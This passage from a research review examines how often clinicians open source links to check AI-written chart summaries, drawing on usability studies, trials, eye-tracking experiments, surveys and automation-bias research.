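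That rate is high, but it is per session, and the nurses had a strong reason to open notes. A word cloud can show that a chart mentions sepsis but not when the sepsis began. Two nurses also found the tool very helpful for verifying data, and two more sometimes used it that way. One nurse described using HARVEST to confirm doubtful diagnoses of hepatitis and pneumonia, because it had gathered all the notes that contained them.

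The researchers also compared the nurses' activity in the wider record system before and after they got HARVEST. Three of the ten nurses reviewed significantly less documentation per patient. Their averages fell from 95.7 actions to 63.1, from 58.2 to 45.4 and from 14.6 to 11.8. They may have been finding the right notes sooner, or reading them inside HARVEST instead. The study had no control group, and the later figures included patients for whom the nurse had not used HARVEST.

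The nurses predicted their own use of HARVEST poorly. Six of the ten said they would keep using it, but nine did in the two months after the study. Among the three nurses who handled heart patients, two expected to continue, but use dropped sharply. Use seems to have lasted where the work was hardest. The two sepsis nurses, whose charts could take three hours each, had used HARVEST for more than 80% of their charts and made it part of their standard procedure.

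### MedKnowts: one scribe made most of the clicks

MedKnowts was a note-writing program tested in a hospital emergency department. It recognized medical terms as the user typed and displayed a card about the latest one beside the note (Murray, Gopinath and colleagues, *MedKnowts*, 2021). The card for heart failure showed relevant laboratory values, links to recent heart scans and snippets from earlier notes. Clicking a snippet opened the full note with the snippet highlighted, much as some source links do now. Unlike a language model, which writes its own statements, MedKnowts copied its snippets from the notes.

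One of the researchers, an emergency physician, used the program for a month with four scribes, assistants who write notes for clinicians. They treated or documented 234 patients. The program automatically displayed 3,614 cards to the scribes as they typed, and users could also open cards by searching or by clicking a term.

| User | Patients | Cards the user opened | Snippets the user clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
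| Physician | 150 | 178 | 3 |
| Scribe 1 | 69 | 33 | 0 |
| Scribe 2 | 50 | 9 | 0 |
| Scribe 3 | 43 | 8 | 0 |
| Scribe 4 | 33 | 55 | 21 |

The scribes clicked 21 times, or about 0.6 times for every 100 cards the program showed them. This isn't a true opening rate, since some cards contained only laboratory charts and others probably went unread while the scribe was typing. The differences between users are more informative. Scribe 4 clicked about 32 times as many snippets per patient as the physician did, although both used the same software in the same department.

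The interviews suggest why. Scribe 4 was the most experienced of the four, saw the job as filtering information for the clinician, and was the only one who searched past notes for things the clinician should know. Scribe 2 didn't read the snippets because writing down what the clinician was saying took all their attention. The physician opened 178 cards, so they clearly wanted information from the old record, but they seldom went on to open the full note. The snippet may have been enough, or the scribe may already have read the note.

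Some users didn't know what the program could do. After a half-hour training session and several shifts, Scribe 4 was still unaware that hovering over a term would display its card. Scribe 1 used the autocomplete feature 8 times in the second shift and 27 times in the third, after starting to use it for laboratory values. Early logs from a new summary tool could show low link use for the same reason, and use could then rise for a while as clinicians discover the links.

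Murray and colleagues considered whether the cards might harm patient care. They answered in part that clinicians are responsible for exploring further and that the data on the cards link back to the original source. Hospitals now make the same argument for AI summaries. In Murray and colleagues' test, the physician followed the cards' links three times in 150 patients, though the logs don't cover notes the physician opened elsewhere in the record.

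### DigiTeam: more notes opened without the links

The Norwegian tool DigiTeam is newer, but a physician wrote most of its summaries. In the test reported in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians used DigiTeam to review three set cases and opened 252 links. *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases* explains that the designers left links off the list of professionals involved in the patient's care because they expected links there to have limited value.

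The same physicians could also open notes from a chronological list, and they did so 721 times, counting only notes that stayed open for at least five seconds. Links accounted for about a quarter of all openings, so a hospital that logged only link clicks would have missed most of the physicians' use of the original notes. The share opened through links varied from case to case.

| Case, in the order reviewed | Pages of notes | Average review time | Notes opened from the list | Links opened |
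|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 997 | 33 min 36 s | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1,863 | 19 min 46 s | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3,050 | 19 min 38 s | 7.0 | 0.9 |

Link use fell by 84% between the first case and the third, while use of the notes list fell by 36%. The third patient had the longest chart by far, so a shortage of material did not cause the drop. Physicians spent less time reviewing the third case, but that explains only part of the drop, since they opened a link about every six minutes in the first case and about every 22 minutes in the third.

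Every physician reviewed the cases in the same order, so the effects of practice, tiredness and the patients themselves cannot be separated. Physicians may also have clicked more links at first to learn what the links did. The drop in clicks is therefore not enough to conclude that physicians stopped checking once they trusted the summaries. Randomizing the order of the cases would have helped a great deal.

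### Answering a question and checking a statement

Clinicians usually click an infobutton to answer a question they already have, such as how to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease. A source link in an AI summary accompanies a statement that already gives the answer. If the summary states that the patient takes 5 mg of a drug, clinicians who believe it have no unanswered question to prompt a click.

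This difference probably makes clinicians less likely to open source links than reference links, but that is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two kinds of link in the same software. The results from the chart tools are consistent with it. HARVEST gave the nurses little more than the name of a problem, and they opened notes in most sessions. MedKnowts displayed the relevant words from the note, and four of its five users rarely or never clicked through. This contrast is weak evidence, because the users and their tasks also differed.

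Several things could push the rate the other way. A source link leads to information about the patient at hand, while clinicians may have to read through a reference page to find the part that applies. Hospitals also tell clinicians to verify AI summaries, but they have no comparable duty to read a drug guide. When a statement surprises clinicians, they have a question to answer, so the source link works much like an infobutton. A wrong but plausible statement does not prompt a question, so clinicians would open its link only if they checked links routinely.

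HARVEST's 72% is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit for AI summaries than as a forecast. The nurses had to find specific facts, had no patients waiting, and couldn't finish their forms from the word cloud alone. An emergency physician may see 35 patients in a shift and can write a note from an AI summary without opening anything else.

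## Observed sessions with source-linked summaries

Researchers can learn more by watching clinicians do a task with a summary than by reading a click log. The published sessions are small, and none of the researchers reported how often clinicians opened the source links. In one study, however, physicians noted for each question whether they had relied on the summary alone.

### Where eight physicians left the summary

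Verma and colleagues tested their heart failure summaries over video calls with six attending physicians and two fellows. Each physician answered the same 19 questions about each of eight patients, such as whether the patient had had an echocardiogram in the past six months. They had the health record for all eight patients and the summary for only four. They had up to 30 minutes per patient, and the researchers asked them to be as accurate and efficient as in ordinary chart review.

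Physicians recorded the source of every answer. They had to write "EHR", for electronic health record, if they had consulted the record at any point to verify the summary. When they had a summary, they credited it alone for 69.5% of the questions, so by their own account they did not check those answers against the record. For the other 30.5%, they went to the record, either to check the summary or to find something it lacked.

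| Topic | Relied on summary alone | Went to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac procedures | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Dry weight (weight without excess fluid) | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Heart valve disease | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| All questions | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Dose of diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Reasons not to give ACE inhibitors (a common heart drug) | 27.6% | 72.4% |

The percentages fit a total of 29 reviews with a summary, which would mean 24 reviews for the top topic, 15 for the middle and 8 for the bottom. The gap between top and bottom is large, but it reflects the habits of only eight people. The questions also covered many of the same topics as the summary's headings, so physicians probably found more of their answers in the summary than they would in everyday work.

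The 30.5% does not measure link use, because the references at the foot of the summary were not clickable. A physician who wanted to see the source had to find the note in the record. One physician had to keep scrolling down to the references to work out how a dry weight from one note related in time to drugs from another. Physicians might have checked more statements if the references had been clickable.

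### Caution or missing information

The risk of harm alone doesn't explain which statements physicians checked. An ACE inhibitor can harm a patient who has reacted badly to one before, and so can the wrong dose of a diuretic. A wrong dry weight is also dangerous, because doctors use it to decide how much fluid to remove, yet physicians accepted the summary's figure in about five out of six reviews.

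Missing information in the summary explains the pattern at least as well. One physician had to remember how to convert an oral diuretic dose to an intravenous one, and wanted the summary to include the conversion. Another asked for the last dose to be identified more clearly. A physician who opens the record for these reasons may not doubt what the summary does state.

To answer the question about ACE inhibitors, physicians often had to trust that something was absent from the record. The summary had a heading for side effects and contraindications, but the model had processed only a few recent notes, such as the latest discharge summary and outpatient visit, so it could easily have missed a bad reaction from ten years earlier. Verma and colleagues suggest that physicians find it easier to confirm a fact in the summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from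 the record.

Some physicians also lost confidence in a whole summary after seeing one fault. One saw "NA" listed as the type of heart failure for a patient who did have heart failure, and from then on relied mostly on the record for that patient. Another found a summary that was completely wrong and became wary of the summaries in general. In both cases, the earlier error influenced how the physician checked later statements.

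Missing information seems the better explanation for most of the pattern, though caution may have contributed. Verma and colleagues could test this with their existing data by looking only at summaries that gave a complete answer. If physicians still went to the record more often for drug contraindications than for valve disease, caution would be the likely reason.

Better source links might not have changed the result for ACE inhibitors much, since a missing fact gives the physician nothing to click.

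### Two comparisons of accuracy

Verma and colleagues compared accuracy in two ways, and the results point in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Summary | Record | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By access: reviews with a summary available against reviews with the record only | 86.7% | 88.1% | .42 |
| By use: answers taken from the summary against answers taken from the record | 88.0% | 86.4% | .51 |

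Neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison by access is the fairer test of the effect of giving physicians a summary, because the researchers decided which patients had one. In the comparison by use, physicians chose when to rely on the summary, probably when its answer was clear. The study's abstract labels the figures by use "with summaries" and "without", so a reader could easily mistake them for the results by access.

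About 12% of the answers that physicians took from the summary were wrong, as were nearly 14% of the answers they took from the record. Physicians sometimes got the answer wrong even after looking at the source, but this doesn't mean that checking was useless, because they may have gone to the record for the harder questions.

Having a summary saved physicians an average of 51 seconds per patient, but the difference was not statistically significant. The more questions they answered from the summary alone, the less time they took (rank correlation −0.62). Difficult patients could explain some of this correlation, since physicians would both take longer on them and consult the record more.

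### Click to inspect

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested a design that saves clinicians from scrolling through a note to find the source. Every sentence in the summary is a source link. Clicking one opens the original note alongside the summary, scrolls to the closest matching sentence and highlights it.

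To find the match, the software converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the vector of the summary sentence, *a*, with the vector *b* of each sentence in the note by calculating their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common. The source sentence with the highest score becomes the cited passage. The software classifies the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower. Clinicians can click the sentence in either case. The developers chose 0.70 after clinicians reviewed matches internally, but did not validate it statistically.

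The label "verified" overstates what a high score shows, because two sentences can be about much the same thing without one supporting the other. "The patient takes warfarin" and "The patient no longer takes warfarin" share nearly all their words and could well score above 0.70. The interface also highlights only one sentence, even when the summary combines several from the same note, so the reader may see support for only part of a claim. Clinicians can notice both problems if they click the link and read the source, but not if they rely on the classification alone.

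The 46 participants were medical students, residents and attending physicians. In half-hour Zoom sessions, they reviewed two synthetic charts, one for an emergency visit with an ankle injury and the other covering several years of outpatient care. They thought aloud and chose which sentences to inspect, while a moderator asked why they had checked particular statements.

Participants gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire. They liked being able to check important or unexpected statements without losing their place. Twenty-two rated their likelihood of recommending the tool at 9 or 10, and six rated it at 6 or less.

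Parambath and colleagues recorded every session on video, but they do not report how many sentences participants opened to see the source, in total or by sentence type. The usability scores do not show this either. They also did not measure how long the checks took or whether participants noticed unsupported statements. If the recordings still exist, someone could count the clicks, but the count would probably be higher than in ordinary use because the sessions featured the link and the moderator was asking about it.

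The three authors disclose that they all own shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface, and that two of them founded it. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024, more than two and a half years before publication. Few clinicians could have had much practice with AI chart summaries by then, so the study captures first impressions of the tool.

### Duke's trial: participants had instructions to verify

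Participants in Duke's randomized trial of Scout had explicit instructions to check its answers. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in randomized order. The tasks were realistic paperwork, such as preparing a cancer patient's history for a tumor board or a summary for a kidney transplant meeting. The researchers excluded anyone who knew the patients, so participants couldn't check Scout's answers against memory.

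Scout cut the average time per case by 37.6%, from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes. Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch, and their times included writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and checking it. Senior physicians then graded the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool the participant had used.

| Grade (0–10) | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
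|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | 0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | 0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

The researchers had decided in advance to call Scout non-inferior if the whole confidence interval lay above −0.5, and it did for all three grades. This is good evidence that people working with Scout produced work of similar quality in less time, but weak evidence that they checked its claims, because the senior physicians never graded Scout's unedited answers. Only four of the 187 claims reviewed manually were wrong, so a participant who copied the answer without opening any evidence cards would probably have received a good grade too.

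The times suggest that most participants checked only some of the claims, even if one look at a note was sometimes enough to check several. If it took ten seconds to open a card, read it and compare it with the claim, checking the 37 claims in an average output from that review would take just over six minutes, as long as participants spent on the whole case.

According to the study's methods, participants had to verify their work in Scout or in the record, but the instruction sheet left room for them not to. They were to stop the clock once they felt comfortable having the case reviewed for further action, which "may mean" verifying the information with the evidence cards or the record.

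Participants felt less sure of their work with Scout. On a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better, they rated their own performance at 24.9 with Scout and 20.1 without it, although they found the work much less demanding with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident when they find information themselves because they become familiar with the source. Participants may also have known that they had left claims unchecked. The researchers suspect that the gap would narrow with experience, but that would be worrying if users merely stopped doubting their work instead of getting better at checking it.

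Participants probably checked more than clinicians do in routine care. They had just been told to verify, knew that a senior physician would grade the result, and could pause the stopwatch if interrupted. They worked on one case at a time and had no patient waiting. But no patient would suffer from their mistakes, and a clinician about to prescribe a drug might check its dose more carefully than a trial participant filling in a form. The risk to patients could lead clinicians to check a few critical statements more often, though that seems unlikely to make up for their lack of time across a whole summary.

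### The cost of checking everything

In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared AI-written summaries with their source texts, marked important omissions and corrected the summaries. In some reviews, software helped by flagging possible problems. The clinicians took about eight seconds per source sentence. At that pace, checking a summary against a chart of only 1,000 sentences would take more than two hours, and many charts are far longer.

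With the software's help, the clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left the other 44% unchanged. They were three co-authors working on benchmark texts, so they don't represent clinicians in general, but they had good reason to be careful.

Physicians in a study at NYU had less time, with ten minutes to review the record and three to edit an account of a patient's hospital stay drafted by either a physician or a language model. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that evaluators perceived more made-up content in the edited AI drafts, although it was not typically severe. The researchers acknowledge that the time limits may have let more errors through. The study did not test source links, so it shows only that made-up content can remain after a physician edits a draft.

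In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that physicians check everything. Their software drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases and placed a plot of the patient's readings beside the text it supported, so that physicians could compare the two without clicking. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and changed an average of 8.3% of the content. They rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no change from writing the report by hand.

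The researchers call this an "accountability paradox", meaning that physicians must verify the whole report, however accurate the draft is, because they are responsible for it. The study doesn't establish this, though it could be true. Zhang and colleagues report ratings of time instead of measured times, and they have no record of which statements the physicians compared with the plots. The physicians also disagreed, with average ratings of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The physicians were approving reports for patients to read, which gave them a stronger reason to check every line than they would have when reading a summary before a visit.

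### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can detect checks made without a click, such as a glance at a quote or a plot. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked clinicians' eyes while they read a source-linked chart summary. The closest experiments involve medical images.

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students, residents and attending physicians judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the 24 recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could also click "View evidence" to open a card describing where on the image to look and what to look for. The card served much the same purpose as a source link, since it gave no second opinion.

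When the AI was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the image 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without it. They also looked at the image for longer, 5.12 seconds compared with 4.26 seconds. The share of their time spent on the image was nearly the same with or without the card, so they mostly took longer over the whole decision.

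The researchers also logged whether participants took any action to check, such as zooming in, inspecting part of the image or, where they could, opening the card. Combining these logs with participants' final answers gives four outcomes for the cases in which the AI was wrong. Han and colleagues report figures for two of them, and the other two follow by subtraction.

| Outcome when the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
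|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice, no logged check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted the advice after a logged check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected the advice after a logged check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected the advice, no logged check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

Even with the card available, participants took no logged action in 62.5% of these cases. In half of those, they still rejected the wrong advice, presumably because they could see the problem in the X-ray, which was in front of them the whole time. A log of clicks would have missed these successful checks. With the card available, participants who took some action to check still accepted the wrong advice a third of the time.

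A reader of a chart summary can check less without clicking, because the source note is usually out of sight until someone opens it, so the click matters more. The experiment doesn't show how often participants opened the card, because the researchers did not record each type of action separately. They also paired the wrong advice with the same six images for every participant. Those images may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the extra looking when the AI was wrong.

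Another eye-tracking study, *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), is more relevant to AI-drafted text. Readers reported on bedside chest X-rays by typing freely, filling in a structured form, or correcting a form that an AI had already filled in. They were most accurate with the AI's draft, and novices gained the most. But they were still less accurate than the AI alone, so on balance their corrections apparently made the drafts worse. More checking does not always reduce errors, particularly when the software is more accurate than the person checking it.

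Reading order may also affect what people check. *Co-Annotator* (2026) describes four residents who examined eye scans for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, with AI-drafted text that linked to the relevant parts of the image. They formed an impression from the image before turning on the AI's guidance. One said they would take a closer look if the text mentioned something they had not noted. Three rated the links as the most helpful feature. Unlike these residents, a clinician who opens an unfamiliar chart and reads the summary first has no impression of their own to compare with the text, so a wrong statement would not look surprising.

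## What clinicians say about checking sources

Doctors also say they open sources when a result surprises them. In May 2026, NBC News interviewed doctors who use OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers medical questions with citations to the literature. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, NBC pressed them on how often they click the links, and most said they did so only after an unexpected result. Gizmodo doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of doctors, so "most" may be only a handful.

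OpenEvidence's click logs would be much better evidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of 270 million queries that 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners submitted between January 2024 and June 2026. Neither that article nor *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a family physician's summary in Common Sense Family Doctor, reports how often clinicians opened citations.

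The editorial published with the study, quoted in Common Sense Family Doctor, notes that the researchers did not evaluate the quality of the answers or how clinicians applied them. The researchers also could not distinguish questions asked during a visit from those asked for preparation or general study. A French-language article, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that three of the study's authors work for the company. If OpenEvidence logs clicks on its citations, a follow-up study should be feasible.

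### Literature citations and links into a chart

A literature citation supports a general claim, such as which drug to try first for high blood pressure. A doctor who opens it has to judge whether the study is sound, supports the claim and applies to the patient. A doctor who opens a note through a source link in a chart summary mainly needs to check that the note agrees with the summary and is still current, which should usually take less time.

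Doctors can also rely on a publication's reputation. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms* surveyed 124 providers and found that only a third reported traditional critical appraisal, while many judged a source's credibility by its reputation. A doctor may accept a claim because it cites a respected journal or a trial they already know. Neither shortcut works well for a progress note about a patient the doctor has never met.

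The number of citations is another obstacle. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, collected 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence's answers to 150 standardized prompts, or about 33 per answer. At ten seconds per citation, a clinician would need five and a half minutes to check one answer. The researchers confirmed no fabricated references, but they did not assess whether the references supported the claims. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of verbatim quotes, also observe that citations often point to broad texts, which clinicians short of time can't check efficiently.

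People seem to prefer sources that are quick to use. In *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, a library tracked clicks on the links it sent with search results. Users clicked 10% of 10,381 links to scholarly articles, compared with 38% of 88 links to UpToDate, a reference work that summarizes the evidence for clinicians. Many users probably needed only a few of the articles, so the 10% doesn't measure how often people verify claims.

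It is hard to predict whether doctors would open chart links more often than literature citations. A chart link takes less effort to open and concerns the patient at hand. But a doctor who has typed a question into OpenEvidence may be curious about the evidence, while a chart summary can appear before the doctor has asked anything. Surprise seems to matter in both settings, since participants in the click-to-inspect sessions also liked being able to check unexpected statements.

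### Written comments on chart summaries

Stanford's pilot of an inpatient chart review tool collected comments on source links. Between July 4 and September 5, 2025, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries. The team invited ratings and free-text comments on every summary and received ratings for 172 and comments on 124. A language model split the comments into 331 segments and labelled each by topic and tone.

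Eleven segments were about the citation feature, and the model labelled seven of them positive. That is about 3% of all the segments, and one or two enthusiasts could have written several of them. Praise for citations also doesn't show how often clinicians open them, because a doctor may find a link reassuring without ever clicking it. All six segments about date timestamps were negative. Dates matter for checking because a statement can match its source and still be out of date.

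At UC San Diego, Kahl and colleagues encouraged six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians to write whatever they liked about each summary, then sorted the comments on 147 summaries into 11 categories. They did not ask specifically about source links, and none of the categories concerned links. One physician complained that a summary had repeated an adverse drug reaction "with different sources", so at least one person was looking at where the statements came from.

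The errors that physicians reported in their comments are better evidence of checking. The physician who reported that "severe" valve disease had become "moderate" cited the cardiology visit and mentioned that a progress note had reviewed earlier heart scans. Others pointed out facts that were in the original notes but missing from the summary. These physicians had clearly read some of the originals. However, their task was to find faults in the software before its launch.

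Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, analysed unprompted discussion in 64 public Reddit threads on hospital discharge, AI documentation and related topics. Most of the threads came from communities for health professionals. Only seven threads were mainly about AI documentation or communication, and the findings on checking rest on four of those. The researchers could not verify contributors' jobs or what they did at work.

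In one thread, a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation described receiving a well-written AI discharge summary that listed new drugs without explaining them. It gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant, and did not mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The medication record already showed what the hospital had given, but a link to it would not have supplied the reasoning the clinician wanted.

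Another thread was about a feature that summarizes patient records. The clinician who started it said the summaries were often wrong, but several others said the tool was useful because it linked each statement to its note. One contributor always read the summary, checked the details of specialist consultations and added what was missing. Even so, they estimated that the tool cut the time by at least half. A self-described children's anaesthetist, who often had only minutes with a long record before urgent surgery, used the summary as a starting point for reading the chart.

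These accounts show that some clinicians value source links and also do real checking. They can't show how common this is, because clinicians who only skim a summary have little reason to post about it.

### Surveys of checking habits

Surveys can reach people who wouldn't volunteer a comment, but researchers have asked about different kinds of checking. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital about AI-drafted documents. Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Gap*, asked medical students, trainees, doctors and faculty in Pakistan about academic work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* covers medical students and residents who use generative AI.

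| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoiacovici and colleagues | 56 staff who used AI for documentation at least weekly | What percentage of AI outputs do you verify line by line before they enter the record? | Mean 70.3% |
| Sajjad and colleagues | 373 people in medical education, practice or research | How do you usually check AI content before using it in academic or research work? | 59.2% usually do not; 31.6% check selected items; 1.3% check nearly everything |
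| *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* | Medical students and residents | How often do you cross-reference AI output with validated textbooks or sources? | 67% most of the time or always |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

The Romanian survey is the most relevant to patient records. Its 56 regular AI users mostly used ChatGPT, most often for referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries. They reported that they did not check about three in ten outputs line by line. Readers of chart summaries may check less, because the surveyed users were checking drafts for the record, presumably often about patients they had treated.

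Nearly two-thirds of these users had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. They reported checking 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among users who had found none. Finding an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. Users who trusted AI's accuracy more tended to check less (rank correlation −0.31). Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether less checking reflects complacency or experienced users concentrating on the documents most likely to contain mistakes.

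The Pakistani figures look much worse, partly because of how the researchers worded the options. The most popular answer combined using AI "mainly to save time, energy, and effort" with usually not verifying its output, so people may have chosen it because they agreed strongly with the first half. In the same survey, 93.8% said they had come across AI information that proved wrong after verification, so most of the people who "usually" don't check must have checked at least once.

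Clinicians' distrust of AI doesn't show how often they check its output. epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, covered 519 clinicians in its *Survey* (2026). About seven in ten used AI at work, and 89% of those users cited lack of trust as a problem. The company reports no figure for how often they verified the output. A doctor can distrust a tool and still accept its answer at the end of a long shift, as the five clinicians at NYU Langone who sometimes skipped full notes may have done.

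### Reported and logged behaviour

Clinicians' estimates of their own computer use can differ widely from logged use. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* compares survey answers from about 200 respondents with their usage records for May and June 2019. The median reported time in the record per patient was 30 minutes, while the logged median was 16.4 minutes. For evening, night and weekend work, the reported median was 8 hours and the logged median was 2.37 hours.

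Some of the gap may arise because the logs can miss activity outside the system. The comparison is also about time, not link use, and nobody appears to have compared how often clinicians say they open source links with how often they do. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found the accuracy of clinicians' self-reports hard to establish because studies used different methods and reached different results. Applying a fixed discount to the Romanian 70.3% would therefore be wrong.

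The true figure is probably lower, though. Checking is a professional duty, so respondents have a reason to overstate how often they do it, and they can easily misremember reading a draft as verifying it. Admissions of not checking are more believable because they don't flatter the respondent. Being asked can also change the answer. In the Pakistani survey, 46.4% of respondents said that taking it had made them more likely to verify AI output.

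Self-reports are still useful for learning why clinicians check sources. A click log can record that a doctor opened a note at 9:14, but only the doctor can explain that they opened it because the dose looked odd. However, doctors cannot report errors they did not notice, so the number of errors they report in a survey is the minimum they encountered.

### Checking only what is surprising

"I check what surprises me" is a reasonable rule for a busy doctor, who will find more errors by opening the source links for a few surprising statements than by opening the same number at random. When a surprising statement turns out to be true, the doctor has learned something important about the patient.

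The rule works best for errors that look wrong. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence's mistakes included a dangerously high drug dose. A pharmacist who handles the drug every week would probably notice the dose and check it, but a doctor who had never prescribed the drug might not realize the dose was wrong.

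The UC San Diego summary that called severe valve disease "moderate" contains an error that is hard to spot, because the summary would read normally with either word. Severe narrowing of the aortic valve can require a replacement valve, while doctors often just monitor moderate narrowing, so the error could delay treatment. A cardiologist who remembered the patient would notice it, but a doctor meeting the patient for the first time would have no reason to open the link.

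In an invented example, a set of summaries contains 100 errors, and doctors open the source link whenever a statement surprises them and always recognize the error once they open it. If doctors who know the patients are surprised by 60 of the errors and doctors new to the patients by only 20, the first group misses 40 errors and the second misses 80, even though both follow the same rule.

Doctors often use AI for subjects they know less about. In the Harvard study, the share of OpenEvidence questions outside the doctor's own field ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty, and was 70% for surgeons. Doctors asking outside their field need the sources most, but a wrong answer is less likely to surprise them.

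Doctors may also look for agreement with their own view and stop when they find it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, observed 12 clinicians as they thought aloud about complex written cases with help from an AI chatbot. When they used the chatbot freely, they tended to scan its answer, pick out one detail that confirmed their thinking and move on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers had them write a note to a specialist first and use it as the prompt. Writing down an assessment before reading a chart summary might help in the same way, by giving the doctor something to compare the summary with.

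Opening links only for odd statements can also lead doctors to trust the software too much over time, because they never discover the plausible errors and may count those statements as correct. The Romanian survey suggests that people with more trust check less.

A safer habit would be to check surprising statements and also a few whose errors could do serious harm, such as those about drug doses, allergies and blood thinners, even when they look right. That would add only a few clicks per summary but wouldn't help with omissions.

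## Experiments on workload, practice and missed errors

Doctors can't report errors they never noticed, but researchers can plant errors in a task and count how many people miss them. Few such experiments involve AI chart summaries. The most informative ones used older software that logged whether people opened the information they needed to catch the error.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists use two terms for relying too much on a machine. Complacency means monitoring or checking the machine less than the task requires. Automation bias means accepting its output too readily, which shows in people's decisions as two kinds of error. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on the software's wrong advice.

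A doctor reading a chart summary can make a commission error, such as accepting the word "moderate" for a severely narrowed heart valve, or an omission error, such as never learning of a transplant assessment because the summary left it out.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor who reads a summary between a phone call and the next patient is in much the same situation. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

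### Looking up a drug after an alert

Most research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control (the supervision of industrial plants and similar systems). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested it in an everyday medical task. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. The students read nine short patient histories and ordered a list of medicines for each patient in a simulated prescribing system. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

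In a third of the scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. In the remaining scenarios, the students had no alerts and knew this. They could always open a standard drug reference inside the system that had the information they needed to spot the error. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

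The students missed the planted error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. They withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios in which the software falsely warned against it, compared with 7.4% of those without alerts.

The system also logged every opening of the drug reference, so the experiment measured checking directly. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed the logs from each student's six uninterrupted scenarios. The table shows what happened in the 240 scenarios of each type, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

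| Alerts | Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | Opened it, caught the error | Opened it, missed the error | Did not open it, caught the error | Did not open it, missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 73 | 40 | 54 | 73 |
| Correct | 44.2% | 98 | 8 | 122 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 15.4% | 20 | 17 | 35 | 168 |

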